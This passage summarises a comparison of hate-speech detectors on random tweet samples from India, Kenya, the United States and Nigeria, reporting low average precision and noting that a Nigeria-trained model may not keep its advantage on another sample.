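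Tonneau and colleagues also drew random samples of tweets from four countries and compared older, score-based detectors on them. The highest average precision (out of 100) was 28 in India, 10 in Kenya, 7 in the United States and 5 in Nigeria. These figures cover all hate speech, not only racism.

Perspective outperformed the other detectors tested in Nigeria, including one that, judging by its name, came from the *NaijaHate* project. In that project's own study, however, the best model had an average precision of about 34 on random Nigerian tweets. The two studies used different periods and definitions, and average precision is unstable when so few tweets are hateful. Still, a detector trained on local data may not keep its advantage on another sample from the same country.
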